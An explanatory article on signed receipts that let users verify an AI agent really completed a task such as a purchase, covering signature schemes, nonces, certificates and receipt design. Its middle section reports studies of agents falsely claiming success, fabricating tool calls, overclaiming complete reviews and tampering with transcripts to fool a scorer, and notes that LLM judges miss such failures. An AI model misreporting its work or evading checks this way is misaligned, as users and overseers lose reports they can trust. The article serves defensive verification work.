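# Signed proof that an AI agent completed a real-world task

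## What has to be proved, who signs and what a digital signature does

Signed proof of task completion lets a person check that an AI agent did what they told it to do, without relying on the agent's own report. An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as opening web pages, placing orders through a shop's software interface and initiating payments. When it stops, it writes a report, which can be wrong because the model generates it like any other text. Someone other than the agent, who was in a position to see the event, therefore signs a statement that it took place, and the person who gave the task checks the signature. Online, the signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute and that anyone can check.

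For example, a user tells an agent to buy a particular model of kettle for at most €60, with delivery by Friday. A few minutes later, the agent answers "done".

### What "done" claims

That one word covers three separate facts:

- The user authorised this purchase, at this price.
- The shop accepted the order and received the money.
- The right kettle reached the user by Friday.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. An agent that buys a €75 kettle has placed a real order without authorisation. A shop that takes the order and the money on Tuesday may still send a toaster, or send the kettle on Saturday. The delivery also has not happened yet when the agent answers, so nobody, including the agent, can know about it.

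The parties who could know are different in each case. The user knows what she asked for, and if she approved the purchase on a screen, the software behind that screen has a record of it. The shop knows whether its order book has an entry. The payment processor, the firm that handles card payments for the shop, knows at least as well as the shop does whether the money moved. Delivery is harder to establish because no one party sees all of it. The shop knows, or thinks it knows, what it packed; the carrier knows that it left a parcel at an address at a certain hour; and only the person who opens the box finds out whether there is a kettle in it. The agent has only what its tools returned, which is second-hand evidence about the order and no evidence about the parcel.

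### Four roles, and where the key sits

The *user* gives the task and pays. The *agent* carries it out. The *key holder*, who is not the agent, uses a secret key to sign a statement that something happened. The *verifier* checks the signed statement and decides whether the task counts as done. For the kettle order, the shop is the natural key holder, and the verifier might be an app on the user's phone or a firm's accounting software that allows the next step to start.

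The value of a signature depends on who holds the signing key. Suppose the agent holds it and calls a shop's interface to place an order. The call times out, but the model treats the timeout as a success and writes "order placed", and software running next to the model signs that sentence. The signature is valid even though there is no order. The agent could also sign a deliberate lie this way. The signature proves only that the report came from the agent and wasn't altered on the way, which the user never doubted.

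In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) makes the same case against the logs that most monitoring products for agents collect. The code that misbehaves also writes the log. An attacker who has taken over the agent, say through instructions hidden in a web page, can omit, alter or invent entries, and the firm that runs the agent can rewrite them too. Figuera proposes giving the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call, so that neither the agent nor its operator holds it. He cites as a precedent Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, into which named witnesses pressed their own seals. The design is a draft by an independent researcher, with working code, and he says no service had adopted it in 2026.

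*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) reports that agents frequently fabricate tool calls and describes a partial solution. Basu puts a secret key in the agent's runtime, the ordinary software that executes the model's tool calls. The runtime tags every tool result with a code computed from that key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot forge a record of a call that never ran. On a benchmark of 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with errors that Basu had planted, the system caught 94.2% of the references to tool calls that did not exist. It would probably catch an agent that claimed to have bought the kettle but never contacted the shop.

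Whether that is enough depends on whom the user distrusts. It helps a lot against a confused model and adds very little overhead, but it does nothing against an attacker who controls the machine or an operator with something to hide, because the runtime is on the agent's side of the transaction. Figuera raises this objection to Basu's design. Basu's codes are also HMACs, a kind of checksum in which the same secret key both makes and checks the code. Anyone who can check a code can therefore forge one, so the user could not show it to a bank or a court as evidence of what the other side did. With a digital signature, people can check a record without being able to forge one.

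The agent must also be unable to use the signing key on its own, even if it cannot read it. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is an open protocol for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a firm that provides an agent and signs approvals for its users to keep the agent from reading the signing key, and from using it except through a trusted surface, a screen run by conventional software on which the user sees and approves the request. This rule is right because an agent that can get a signing service to sign whatever it sends effectively has the key, even if it cannot read it.

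AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also allows a single company to fill several or even all of the protocol's roles. If a marketplace runs both the shop and the shopping assistant, the model may still have no access to the shop's key, but the signer is no longer independent of the firm that operates the agent. AP2's term "verifier" can also confuse readers, because it means the party that checks the user's permission, typically the shop. That party then signs the receipt, so in the kettle example AP2's verifier is the key holder.

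### What a signature scheme guarantees

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the digital signature in 1976. The definition of security that cryptographers still work with comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. In its bare form a signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

- *Key generation* takes a security parameter *k*, which sets how long the keys are, together with random bits, and returns a matching pair: a public key *pk* and a secret key *sk*.
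- *Signing* takes a message *m* and the secret key *sk* and returns a signature *s*.
- *Verification* takes *pk*, *m* and *s* and returns true or false.

The kettle shop runs key generation once, publishes *pk* and keeps *sk* on a well-guarded server. The shop signs a receipt for the order. The user's phone verifies the receipt without needing a secret or contacting the shop.

A signature scheme is useful only if nobody but the key holder can produce signatures that verify. The standard requirement is *unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack*, which means that someone without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature on a message the key holder has not signed, even after persuading the key holder to sign any number of messages of the attacker's choice. Cryptographers usually state this as a game between a forger and a referee.

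1. The referee runs key generation and gives the forger *pk*.
2. The forger submits messages *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃ and so on, and gets a genuine signature on each. He may pick every message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.
3. The forger hands in a message *m*\* and a signature *s*\*. He wins if verification returns true for (*pk*, *m*\*, *s*\*) and *m*\* was not among the messages he submitted.

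The scheme is unforgeable if every forger that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in *k*) has only a negligible probability of winning. A probability is negligible if it eventually drops below one over any polynomial in *k* as the keys get longer.

Goldwasser and colleagues defend Step 2, which may seem too generous to the forger, with the example of a notary, who has to sign more or less any document a client presents. An online shop is in a similar position. Under AP2, the shop has to sign the contents of a cart before the agent can pay for it, and the agent decides what goes into the cart. A malicious agent, or an attacker steering an agent, could collect thousands of the shop's signatures on carts of its own design without spending any money.

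Older schemes did break under this kind of help. In textbook RSA, the signature on a product of two numbers is the product of their signatures. In a toy example, a verifier cubes the signature, divides by 33 and checks that the remainder equals the message. The signature on the message 2 is 29, and the signature on 7 is 28. A forger who has asked for both multiplies them to get 812, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. The cube of 20 is 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 14, so 20 is a valid signature on the message 14, which the key holder never signed. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a practical fix, which is to accept only messages of a special form, such as those containing a long checksum, so that the product of two acceptable messages is almost never acceptable itself.

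The forger in the game also wins if *m*\* is a string of random bits that no shop would ever sign. Goldwasser and colleagues call this weakest kind of success an existential forgery, and concede that it may be only a minor nuisance. Ruling it out anyway means nobody has to argue about which strings are meaningful (a real order number also looks like random digits). Figuera's protocol relies on its signature scheme preventing existential forgery in this game, a property usually abbreviated EUF-CMA.

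Digital signatures don't give an absolute guarantee against forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging signatures in their scheme is as hard as splitting certain large numbers into their prime factors. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but a great many people have tried and failed to find a fast way to do it. That is enough assurance for low-stakes tasks.

The definition does not count obtaining a real signature and passing it around as forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same is true of signatures on paper. This matters a great deal for receipts, because an agent can show last month's kettle receipt as proof of this month's purchase without forging anything, and the signature will verify. The signature scheme does not prevent this, so the shop has to guard against it in what it writes into the message.

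### Hashes, nonces and certificates

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a document. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing the price in an order from €60 to €600 produces a completely different hash. Different documents with the same hash must exist, but finding a pair without exploiting a weakness in the function would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than anyone can make. A short signed message can therefore identify a long document by including its hash. A receipt that contains the hash of the kettle order refers to that order and no other, and anyone who has the order can recompute the hash and compare.

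A hash does not keep the document secret, though, because someone who can guess the document can hash the guess and see whether it matches. A shop's limited catalogue makes a cart easier to guess. AP2's payment documents carry a hash of the cart as the shop signed it, so that payment firms need not see what is in the cart. To prevent guessing, AP2 requires the shop to use a signature method that mixes in fresh randomness, which gives the same cart many valid signatures and therefore many hashes. If the method always produced the same signature for the same message, a snoop could ask the shop to sign an identical cart and compare the hashes.

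A *nonce* is a random value used only once, and it is the standard way to prevent an old receipt from being passed off as new. The user's software picks a new nonce, sends it with the request, and accepts only a receipt in which the shop has signed that same value. An old receipt fails this check because it has a different nonce or none. The sample permission in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* contains a 128-bit nonce, which is long enough that two honest parties are very unlikely to pick the same value by accident. The agent signs that nonce to show the shop that its permission is fresh. To confirm that the shop's receipt is also fresh, a verifier needs the nonce, or something equally specific to the request, in the part that the shop signs.

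A *certificate* ties a public key to a name. The mathematics above does not do this, so a fraudulent agent can generate a key pair, label the public key as the kettle shop's, sign a false receipt and hand over both, and the receipt will verify. The verifier therefore has to get the shop's public key from somewhere other than the agent. Usually a certificate authority, a firm that checks identities, signs a statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or web domain until a given date. The verifier already has the authority's public key, as every web browser does for a long list of authorities. It uses that key to check the certificate, and then uses the key in the certificate to check the receipt.

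Figuera uses a simpler method, which he calls a stopgap: a single signed file that lists each service's name and public key, and that users have to refresh every 24 hours. With either method, the chain of signatures ends at a list that somebody compiled and the verifier has decided to trust. A certificate also confirms only identity, so a swindler can hold a valid one in his company's real name.

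### Permission before, outcome after

Almost every scheme for purchases by agents uses two signed documents that are easy to confuse. A *mandate* is a signed statement, made beforehand, of what the agent may buy or pay. A *receipt* is a signed statement, made afterwards, that the shop or the payment processor accepted or rejected the order or the payment.

Suppose an agent uses AP2 to buy the kettle while its user is at work. In the morning, the user approves a set of limits on a trusted surface: this model of kettle, these shops, no more than €60. The surface signs the limits in what AP2 calls an open mandate, which also names the agent's public key. Later the agent finds the kettle for €55 and fills a cart, and the shop signs the cart. The agent then signs a closed mandate with its own key. This mandate uses a hash to tie the morning's permission to that particular cart.

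At this point, the user's side, the shop and the agent have each signed, and all three signatures verify, but no money has moved. The agent may crash before it sends anything, the card issuer may decline the payment, or the shop may sell its last kettle to someone else. The mandate would still be valid in each case because it covers only permission. In this mode the agent itself signs the closed mandate, so accepting it as proof of purchase would let the agent sign its own report.

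A verifier that only looks for the shop's signature would mistake a signed cart for a receipt. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the shop signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil it. That signature is genuine and covers the right kettle at the right price, but it comes before payment. Even an actual receipt can record a rejection, since the shop has to return a signed one whether it accepts or rejects the mandate. So the software has to read what the shop signed as well as check the signature.

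A receipt also doesn't prove that the user authorised the order. If the agent buys the €75 kettle, the shop's receipt is genuine evidence of an order that the user never authorised. To prove both the authorisation and the order, the verifier needs the mandate and the receipt, and needs to know that they belong together, which is why AP2's rules for disputes require the hash in the receipt to match the mandate. Neither document contains the Friday deadline. AP2's published limits for mandates cover things such as the shop, the items, the amount and the payment date, but not the delivery date, although the protocol lets others define new limits.

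The word "receipt" does not yet have a settled meaning. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards) hosts a June 2026 draft on "delegation receipts" in which the receipt is a mandate, the user's signed authorisation, published before the agent does anything. In *EP Authorization Receipts*, another 2026 IETF draft, the receipt records the final use of an approval and serves only as evidence, while a separate server decides what to authorise. A buyer who is told that a system "produces a signed receipt for every action" should ask who signs it and whether that happens before or after the action.

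### The claim a valid signature supports

Suppose the verifier has a document that reads as a receipt for the kettle, with a signature that verifies under the shop's public key. This shows that the shop sold the user a kettle only under conditions that the verification algorithm doesn't check. The certificate must correctly identify the key's owner, the key must not have leaked, and the shop must be neither mistaken nor dishonest about its own order book.

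*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the origin of an action from its correctness, since signatures, logs and monitoring cannot prove in advance that an action will be correct, safe or compliant. It proposes that before acting, an agent should attach a short mathematical proof that the action satisfies stated constraints. For the kettle, such a proof might show that an order of €55 is within a limit of €60. This would be a stronger kind of mandate, but it would not be evidence that anyone bought the kettle.

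When a signature on a message verifies under a public key, it supports the conclusion that someone with the matching private key signed those exact bytes.

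## How often agents report work as done that was not done

Few people would collect a shop's signature for a €55 kettle if agents' reports were nearly always right. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents claim to have finished work that they haven't, and found rates from a few percent to more than 90%. The studies tested different agents and tasks, and they also calculated the rates differently. Researchers often give false claims as a share of failed tasks. But a user who sees only the agent's "done" message needs to know what share of those messages are false, which can be much lower if most tasks succeed.

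### Claims checked against a database

A *false success* is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it isn't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle refunds, flight changes and similar requests from simulated customers. After each run, a program compares the database with the state the task called for. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures (36%) the agent's closing message claimed an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

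Most runs succeeded, so the user's risk was smaller than these figures suggest. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false, or about 12% in the airline and retail tasks. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false successes made up only 3% of failures. The independent check may explain the difference, but Advani's data included only one domain with such a check.

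The same study's highest overall figure, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps for things like email, payments and shopping. Agents there end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording, and automated tests check whether the apps are in the right state. Agents falsely reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs. The simulated Amazon app had the lowest rate, 65.2%. The count of failed runs excludes runs that stopped without writing a status and two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" every time they finished. The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success claims were false. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about agents in use now.

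More recent models also do badly when a website misleads them. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested six browser agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents did 519 tasks on seven websites that the researchers hosted themselves, once normally and once with a change such as a decoy record, a temporary error or a misleading "Saved" message. The researchers scored each run on what the website's server had stored. On the altered sites, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. (An agent can declare a run finished without claiming that it succeeded, so the rate of false claims may be somewhat lower.)

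In one set of changes, the researchers' software intercepted the agent's request, returned a forged success message and left the server unchanged. Agents failed 70% of those runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a return on an Amazon-style shop, received the forged message and stopped without checking the order's status. A signed receipt would have helped here, because the interceptor didn't have the shop's key. Yin and colleagues made the sites difficult on purpose, so their rates don't describe ordinary browsing, but the changes lowered people's success rate by only 10 points, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents.

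### Tools that report success after failing

How often an agent makes a false report depends heavily on how the tool signals an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool for a value it could get nowhere else, such as an account balance or a stock level, and rigged the tool so that it never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not providing one, such as that the agent had no access to balances. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the responses and was shown the tool's actual output.

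The rate depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. It was 10.2% under a neutral prompt and 14.1% under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on what the tool returned. Under the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a framework for building agents, it was 24.7%, though the test procedure was slightly different. The form of the tool's failure mattered far more. Under the prompt to rely on what the tool returned, the model was never dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the status was "ok" and the value read "[REDACTED]". The rate was 23.3% for garbled values and 3.5% for results that broke off before the value.

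Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87% by telling the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and to choose the second whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. Two other instructions, which told the model to check the result but gave it no explicit way to report failure, left the rate at 4.5% and 6.5%. The gain was proportionally smaller when they added the first instruction to the prompts of existing frameworks. CrewAI's rate, for example, fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on held-out subject areas. Every tool call in the benchmark fails, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly mark a good result as failed. The tools were also simulated, and most of the evidence comes from one fairly old model, although three others showed the same pattern.

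*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate web services from the command line and found that real software misleads them in the same way. Many commands prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm that files should be deleted. When an agent runs such a command, nobody is there to answer, and the software that runs the agent's commands usually closes the program's input. The program then takes its default answer and may exit with status 0, the conventional code for success. Yang and colleagues tested 156 commands this way, and 18 (11.5%) returned status 0 without carrying out the requested action. Seven of the eight widely used agent programs they examined, including Claude Code and Codex, close the input when no terminal is attached.

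One study tested five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 15 tasks, such as database migrations, deployments and credential handling, in which an unanswered question blocked the required action. Each model attempted each task three times, for 225 runs in all, and a script that the agent never saw checked the final state. With the input closed, 153 runs succeeded and 34 ended in a false success. In one case, a migration script had dropped a database and returned 0, and the agent reported that the rows were still there.

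The system that gives the study its name keeps the input open, detects from the operating system that a program is waiting for an answer, and tells the agent what the program is waiting for. False successes fell to 9 and real successes rose to 176 without any change to the models. A version that interrupted the waiting program but didn't explain why left 20 false successes, so the explanation accounted for much of the gain. Yang and colleagues call that explanation a receipt, but it is unsigned and comes from software on the agent's own side.

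### Claims about the agent's own work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. The agents' tools worked, so faulty tools can't explain the results. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers then checked the transcript to see which files' contents had reached the model. They leniently counted a file as covered if the model had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

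In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had seen at least part of every file.

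These rates are for long and tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues say that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the numbers to all agent work. In the kettle example, an agent might report comparing ten shops after visiting three. Its transcript would show that the report was false, because the report is about the agent's own actions. A transcript can't show in the same way whether the shop accepted the order, because that happened on somebody else's computer.

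### Error and deceit

A false report can be an honest mistake, where the agent's evidence pointed to success, or deceit, where the system registered the failure and reported success to mislead. None of these designs can establish deceit. Advani's and Yin's designs compare a claim or declaration with the final state, which shows that the report was wrong but not why. Yang's can identify one cause of error, because the researchers changed only how the agent's software handled the unanswered question, and most of the false successes disappeared.

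Sethi and colleagues use the word "dishonest", but their category includes an agent that passes on an obviously invalid account balance, "#Zx!!". The success of the status line suggests that the model could usually recognise an unusable result when the prompt gave it a place to report one, so inability is a less likely explanation. However, a model that answers because its instructions call for an answer isn't necessarily trying to mislead.

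Smyth and colleagues come closest, because the evidence against the claim was already in the agent's context. But they make no inference about intent, and an agent may have lost track of which files it had opened. Advani read the reasoning text of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the worst model on tau2-bench, and found that it typically gave reasons why the action should have worked, then stated that it had. That looks more like wishful thinking than concealment, as far as one can trust a model's written reasoning.

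Smyth and colleagues cite stronger evidence of deceit from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Some of those agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The user's task is left undone whether the agent is mistaken or deceitful. A clearer error message can correct a mistaken agent, but an agent that fakes its own records can ignore the message.

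### Asking another model to check

Many firms have a second model read the transcript and decide whether the first one finished the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tau2-bench runs and measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

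The best score any judge reached under any prompt was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help (0.632). Advani's explanation is that the judges treat confident wording as a sign of completion, and false successes are full of it. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the classifier depends on the vocabulary of its subject, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues trained a similar classifier on their own runs, and it caught only 6 of the 34 false successes when flagging the same share of runs.

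*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a better judge, a Microsoft verifier that writes specific criteria for each task and looks for evidence of each one in the agent's screenshots. It agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with each other, and wrongly passed only 1% to 8% of failed runs, so 0.65 isn't a ceiling for every judge. But the human labelers were judging recorded runs, and a page that wrongly shows "order placed" could mislead them as easily as the model.

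In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that could read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model acting as judge matched it on 95. The user's software can't read the kettle shop's database, so it needs the shop's signed receipt.

### No measurements of real purchases

None of these studies covers a real purchase, and no published study appears to have checked agents' claims against real shops' order records. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests agents on 153 purchases, bookings, applications and similar tasks on 144 live websites, but its software blocks the final request, so no shop receives an order. It measured how often agents reached that request with the right details (33.3% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.5% for GPT-5.4), but not how often they falsely claimed success. Nobody therefore knows what share of "done"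 messages about real purchases are false. The rate could well be lower than in these experiments, because ordinary shops don't set traps and a checkout usually ends with an explicit confirmation.

Even without that number, clear error messages and an explicit way to report failure take little work to add and are worth having, but their effect is limited. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks, reporting failed actions to the agent reduced the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%, since every action can work while the task as a whole fails. If the card issuer declines the payment for the kettle, a plain error message will probably stop the agent from reporting a purchase. If the connection drops just after the agent presses "buy", there may be no message, and neither the agent nor anyone who reads its transcript can tell whether the order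 exists without asking the shop.

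## How to build a receipt that proves one particular purchase

To prove that the user's kettle order exists, the shop has to sign details that match only that order. If it signed only "order accepted", the statement would be true of any order the shop had accepted, and an agent that obtained it once could show it to every user for every later task.

### What the shop has to sign

The signed text should first identify the goods by product number and quantity, so that the agent can't pass off a receipt for a toaster as a receipt for the kettle, a trick known as substitution. Figuera puts only hashes of the request and the response in his receipts, which keeps each one at 467 bytes however large the order is, but a hash is useful only to someone who has the document. Basu adds a few plain facts about the result, such as how many items a search found, and this mixture suits a purchase better.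 The shop can include the values that the verifier will compare as plain text and cover the rest of the order with a hash. The hashed order has to include the delivery address, because otherwise a dishonest agent could have the right kettle sent to somebody else.

These details would also match last month's order for the same kettle, so the shop also has to copy in the nonce that the agent passes on from the user's software. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft hosted by the IETF, defines signed records of whether an agent was allowed to use a tool. They have a timestamp but no nonce unless the implementer adds one. Farley recommends rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when someone presents them as current. That rule would exclude last month's receipt, but an agent asked to buy a second kettle in the afternoon could reuse the receipt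 from that morning. Figuera's receipts contain a hash of the authorisation token that the agent showed to the service. The hash works like a nonce if the user issues a new token for every task, but not if the agent keeps one token for months.

The nonce also helps when the connection drops just after the agent presses "buy". If the shop allows only one order per nonce, retrying with the same nonce returns the first receipt instead of buying a second kettle. The user's software can also use the nonce to request the receipt directly from the shop, even if the agent has crashed.

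The receipt also has to identify the buyer. If the agent works for both the user and a neighbour who wants the same kettle, it could place one order on the neighbour's account, attach the user's nonce, and show the user the receipt. The product and the nonce would both be right, but the kettle would belong to the neighbour. Including the buyer's account number prevents this, and the number can be meaningless outside the shop. AP2's receipts use the mandate's hash instead.

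The next fields are the amount and the currency. Without the amount, a receipt for the right kettle at €75 would pass despite a €60 limit. The shop should sign the total it charges, including delivery, because a €55 kettle with €6.90 postage exceeds that limit. The currency needs its own field because "55" could mean pounds.

The time of signing lets the user match the receipt to a bank statement. An expiry time sets how long a verifier may assume that the order still stands without asking the shop again, though the sale itself doesn't lapse at that time.

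Finally, the receipt needs a status, because shops sign refusals too. The status in Figuera's receipts can be "success", "error" or "denied". Order and payment should have separate status fields, since many shops only reserve the money when they take an order and collect it when they send the goods. A document type field keeps a signed cart from passing as a receipt. Farley likewise warns verifiers not to treat his "allow" receipts as evidence that a tool ran.

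The finished receipt for the kettle could look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "order_receipt",
    "shop": "kettleshop.example",
    "order_id": "K-20417",
    "item": "KX-200",
    "quantity": 1,
    "order_hash": "9c41...e07a",
    "nonce": "5f0c...b2d8",
    "buyer": "acct-7731",
    "total_cents": 5500,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "order_status": "accepted",
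    "payment_status": "paid",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-06T12:04:09Z",
    "status_valid_until": "2026-10-06T12:19:09Z"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "kettleshop-key-3",
    "sig": "a37e...19c4"
  }
}
```

The field names are examples, but the division into a payload and a signature follows Farley's draft. The signature part contains the algorithm name (`alg`), the key identifier (`kid`) and the signature itself (`sig`).

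Anyone who sees this receipt can read all of it. Farley's draft has an optional mode for users who want to show, say, the total to an employer without revealing what they bought. The signer hashes each field together with its own random value of at least 16 bytes, so that nobody can guess a hidden field from its hash, and then signs a single hash that covers all the fields. The user can reveal one field and its random value, plus a few hashes that connect it to the signed hash.

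### Why both sides need the same bytes

A signature covers bytes, and the same data can have many byte forms. The receipt above is written in JSON, a common text format for data, in which these two lines mean the same thing:

```
{"total_cents":5500,"currency":"EUR"}
{"currency": "EUR", "total_cents": 5500}
```

If the shop signs the first line and a program along the way saves it as the second, the signature check fails even though the purchase details are unchanged. The usual solution is a *canonical form*, a single way of writing any given data. RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines one for JSON: it sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements and fixes how numbers are written. In Farley's procedure, the signer converts the payload to this form, signs the resulting bytes and sends the original payload. The verifier repeats the conversion and checks the signature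 against the bytes it gets.

The rule for what to sign has to be exact. The April 2026 version of Farley's draft gave two conflicting rules. The signing instructions applied the signature to the canonical bytes, but a later section, headed as a clarification, required a signature on the SHA-256 hash of those bytes. A phone that followed one rule would have rejected every genuine receipt from a shop that followed the other. The August version requires a signature on the bytes themselves. It also describes two receipt layouts, because an older one is still in use, and each has its own rule about which part to sign.

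A verifier should reject any receipt with a repeated field, because two programs could accept the same bytes but read them differently, which is worse than rejecting a genuine receipt. Suppose a receipt contains `total_cents` twice, first as 5500 and then as 7500. Some JSON software keeps the first value and some keeps the last, so the program that checks the signature and the program that checks the price could read different totals.

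### Checking the receipt

The verifier starts work before the agent does. Ordinary software should perform all these steps, because a language model can misread a receipt as easily as a web page.

1. Decide which shops' receipts will count, and get their public keys without going through the agent.
2. Store the task as values: one KX-200, at most 6,000 cents in euros including delivery, account acct-7731, the user's address. Draw a new 128-bit nonce and store it as unused.
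3. When a receipt arrives, parse it strictly. Reject it if a field is missing, repeated or of the wrong kind, or if the type isn't "order_receipt".
4. Look up the key named in `kid` in the list from step 1. Reject the receipt if the key isn't there, belongs to a different shop from the one named in the payload, or has been withdrawn.
5. Convert the payload to canonical form and verify the signature. Until this step succeeds, anyone could have written the contents.
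6. Compare the nonce with the stored one. Reject the receipt if they differ or if the nonce has already been used.
7. Hash the full order document and compare the result with `order_hash`. Then compare the item, quantity, buyer and address with the task.
8. Check that the total is within the limit and in the right currency.
9. Check that the shop accepted the order and received the payment, and that the status hasn't expired. If it has, ask the shop for a new signed status.
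10. If every check passes, mark the nonce as used and record the order as proven. Otherwise, report which check failed.

For step 1, Farley prefers a list of keys that the verifier downloads from the signer's web address, where the site's certificate authenticates it. He also accepts a key that the verifier's operator installed by hand. He forbids trusting a key just because it came inside the receipt, and calls a signature checked that way worse than none because it gives false assurance. The rule followed a public test that identified keys inside receipts as a gap in an earlier draft.

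For withdrawn keys in step 4, the date on a receipt is unreliable, because anyone who steals a key can put any date on a receipt. Figuera therefore uses the time at which an independent public log recorded the receipt. Only receipts logged before the key was withdrawn remain valid.

Creating and checking receipts is fast enough to be practical. Figuera measured median times of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one on an ordinary laptop. Both times include encryption and a simulated log.

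### Three receipts, one task

The user's software sends out the kettle task at 12:01 (UTC) on 6 October with the nonce 5f0c...b2d8. The agent could come back with any of these three receipts, all of which the shop really signed:

| Check | Task requires | Today's kettle | Last month's kettle | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | 5f0c...b2d8 | 5f0c...b2d8 | **81aa...47e3** | 5f0c...b2d8 |
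| Item | KX-200 | KX-200 | KX-200 | **KX-100** |
| Total | At most €60 | €55 | €55 | €32 |
| Signed | After 12:01, 6 October | 12:04, 6 October | **09:30, 8 September** | 12:04, 6 October |
| Result | | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Last month's receipt has the right kettle, buyer and price. If the order document contains no date or order number, its hash matches too. The receipt still fails at step 6 because the shop couldn't have signed a nonce that didn't exist yet. The receipt for the cheaper model passes that step because the agent sent the new nonce with its order. Its €32 price is also well within the limit, so a verifier that checked only the signature, the nonce and the price would accept it.

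Step 10 reports which check failed because the two rejections call for different responses. Last month's receipt doesn't show whether the agent bought anything today, so the user's software should ask the shop whether it has an order with the new nonce. The third receipt proves that an order for the wrong kettle is open and paid for. If the agent simply tries again, the user will end up with two kettles, so the agent has to cancel the first order and start again with a new nonce.

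### Orders that change after the shop has signed

A receipt records a past event, and later events don't change what the shop signed. For example, the shop signs the receipt at 12:04, and at 12:05 the agent mistakes the order for a duplicate and cancels it. At 12:10 the receipt still passes all ten steps, because the shop did accept the order at 12:04 and the status doesn't expire until 12:19.

One remedy is for the verifier to send the shop the order number with a new nonce, and for the shop to sign the order's current status. This catches the cancellation, but the shop has to run a service to answer these requests, and the verifier loses the ability to work offline, which Farley lists as a main advantage of signed receipts. The answer can also be out of date a minute later, so the best time to ask is just before something depends on it, for example before a firm's accounting software books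 the expense.

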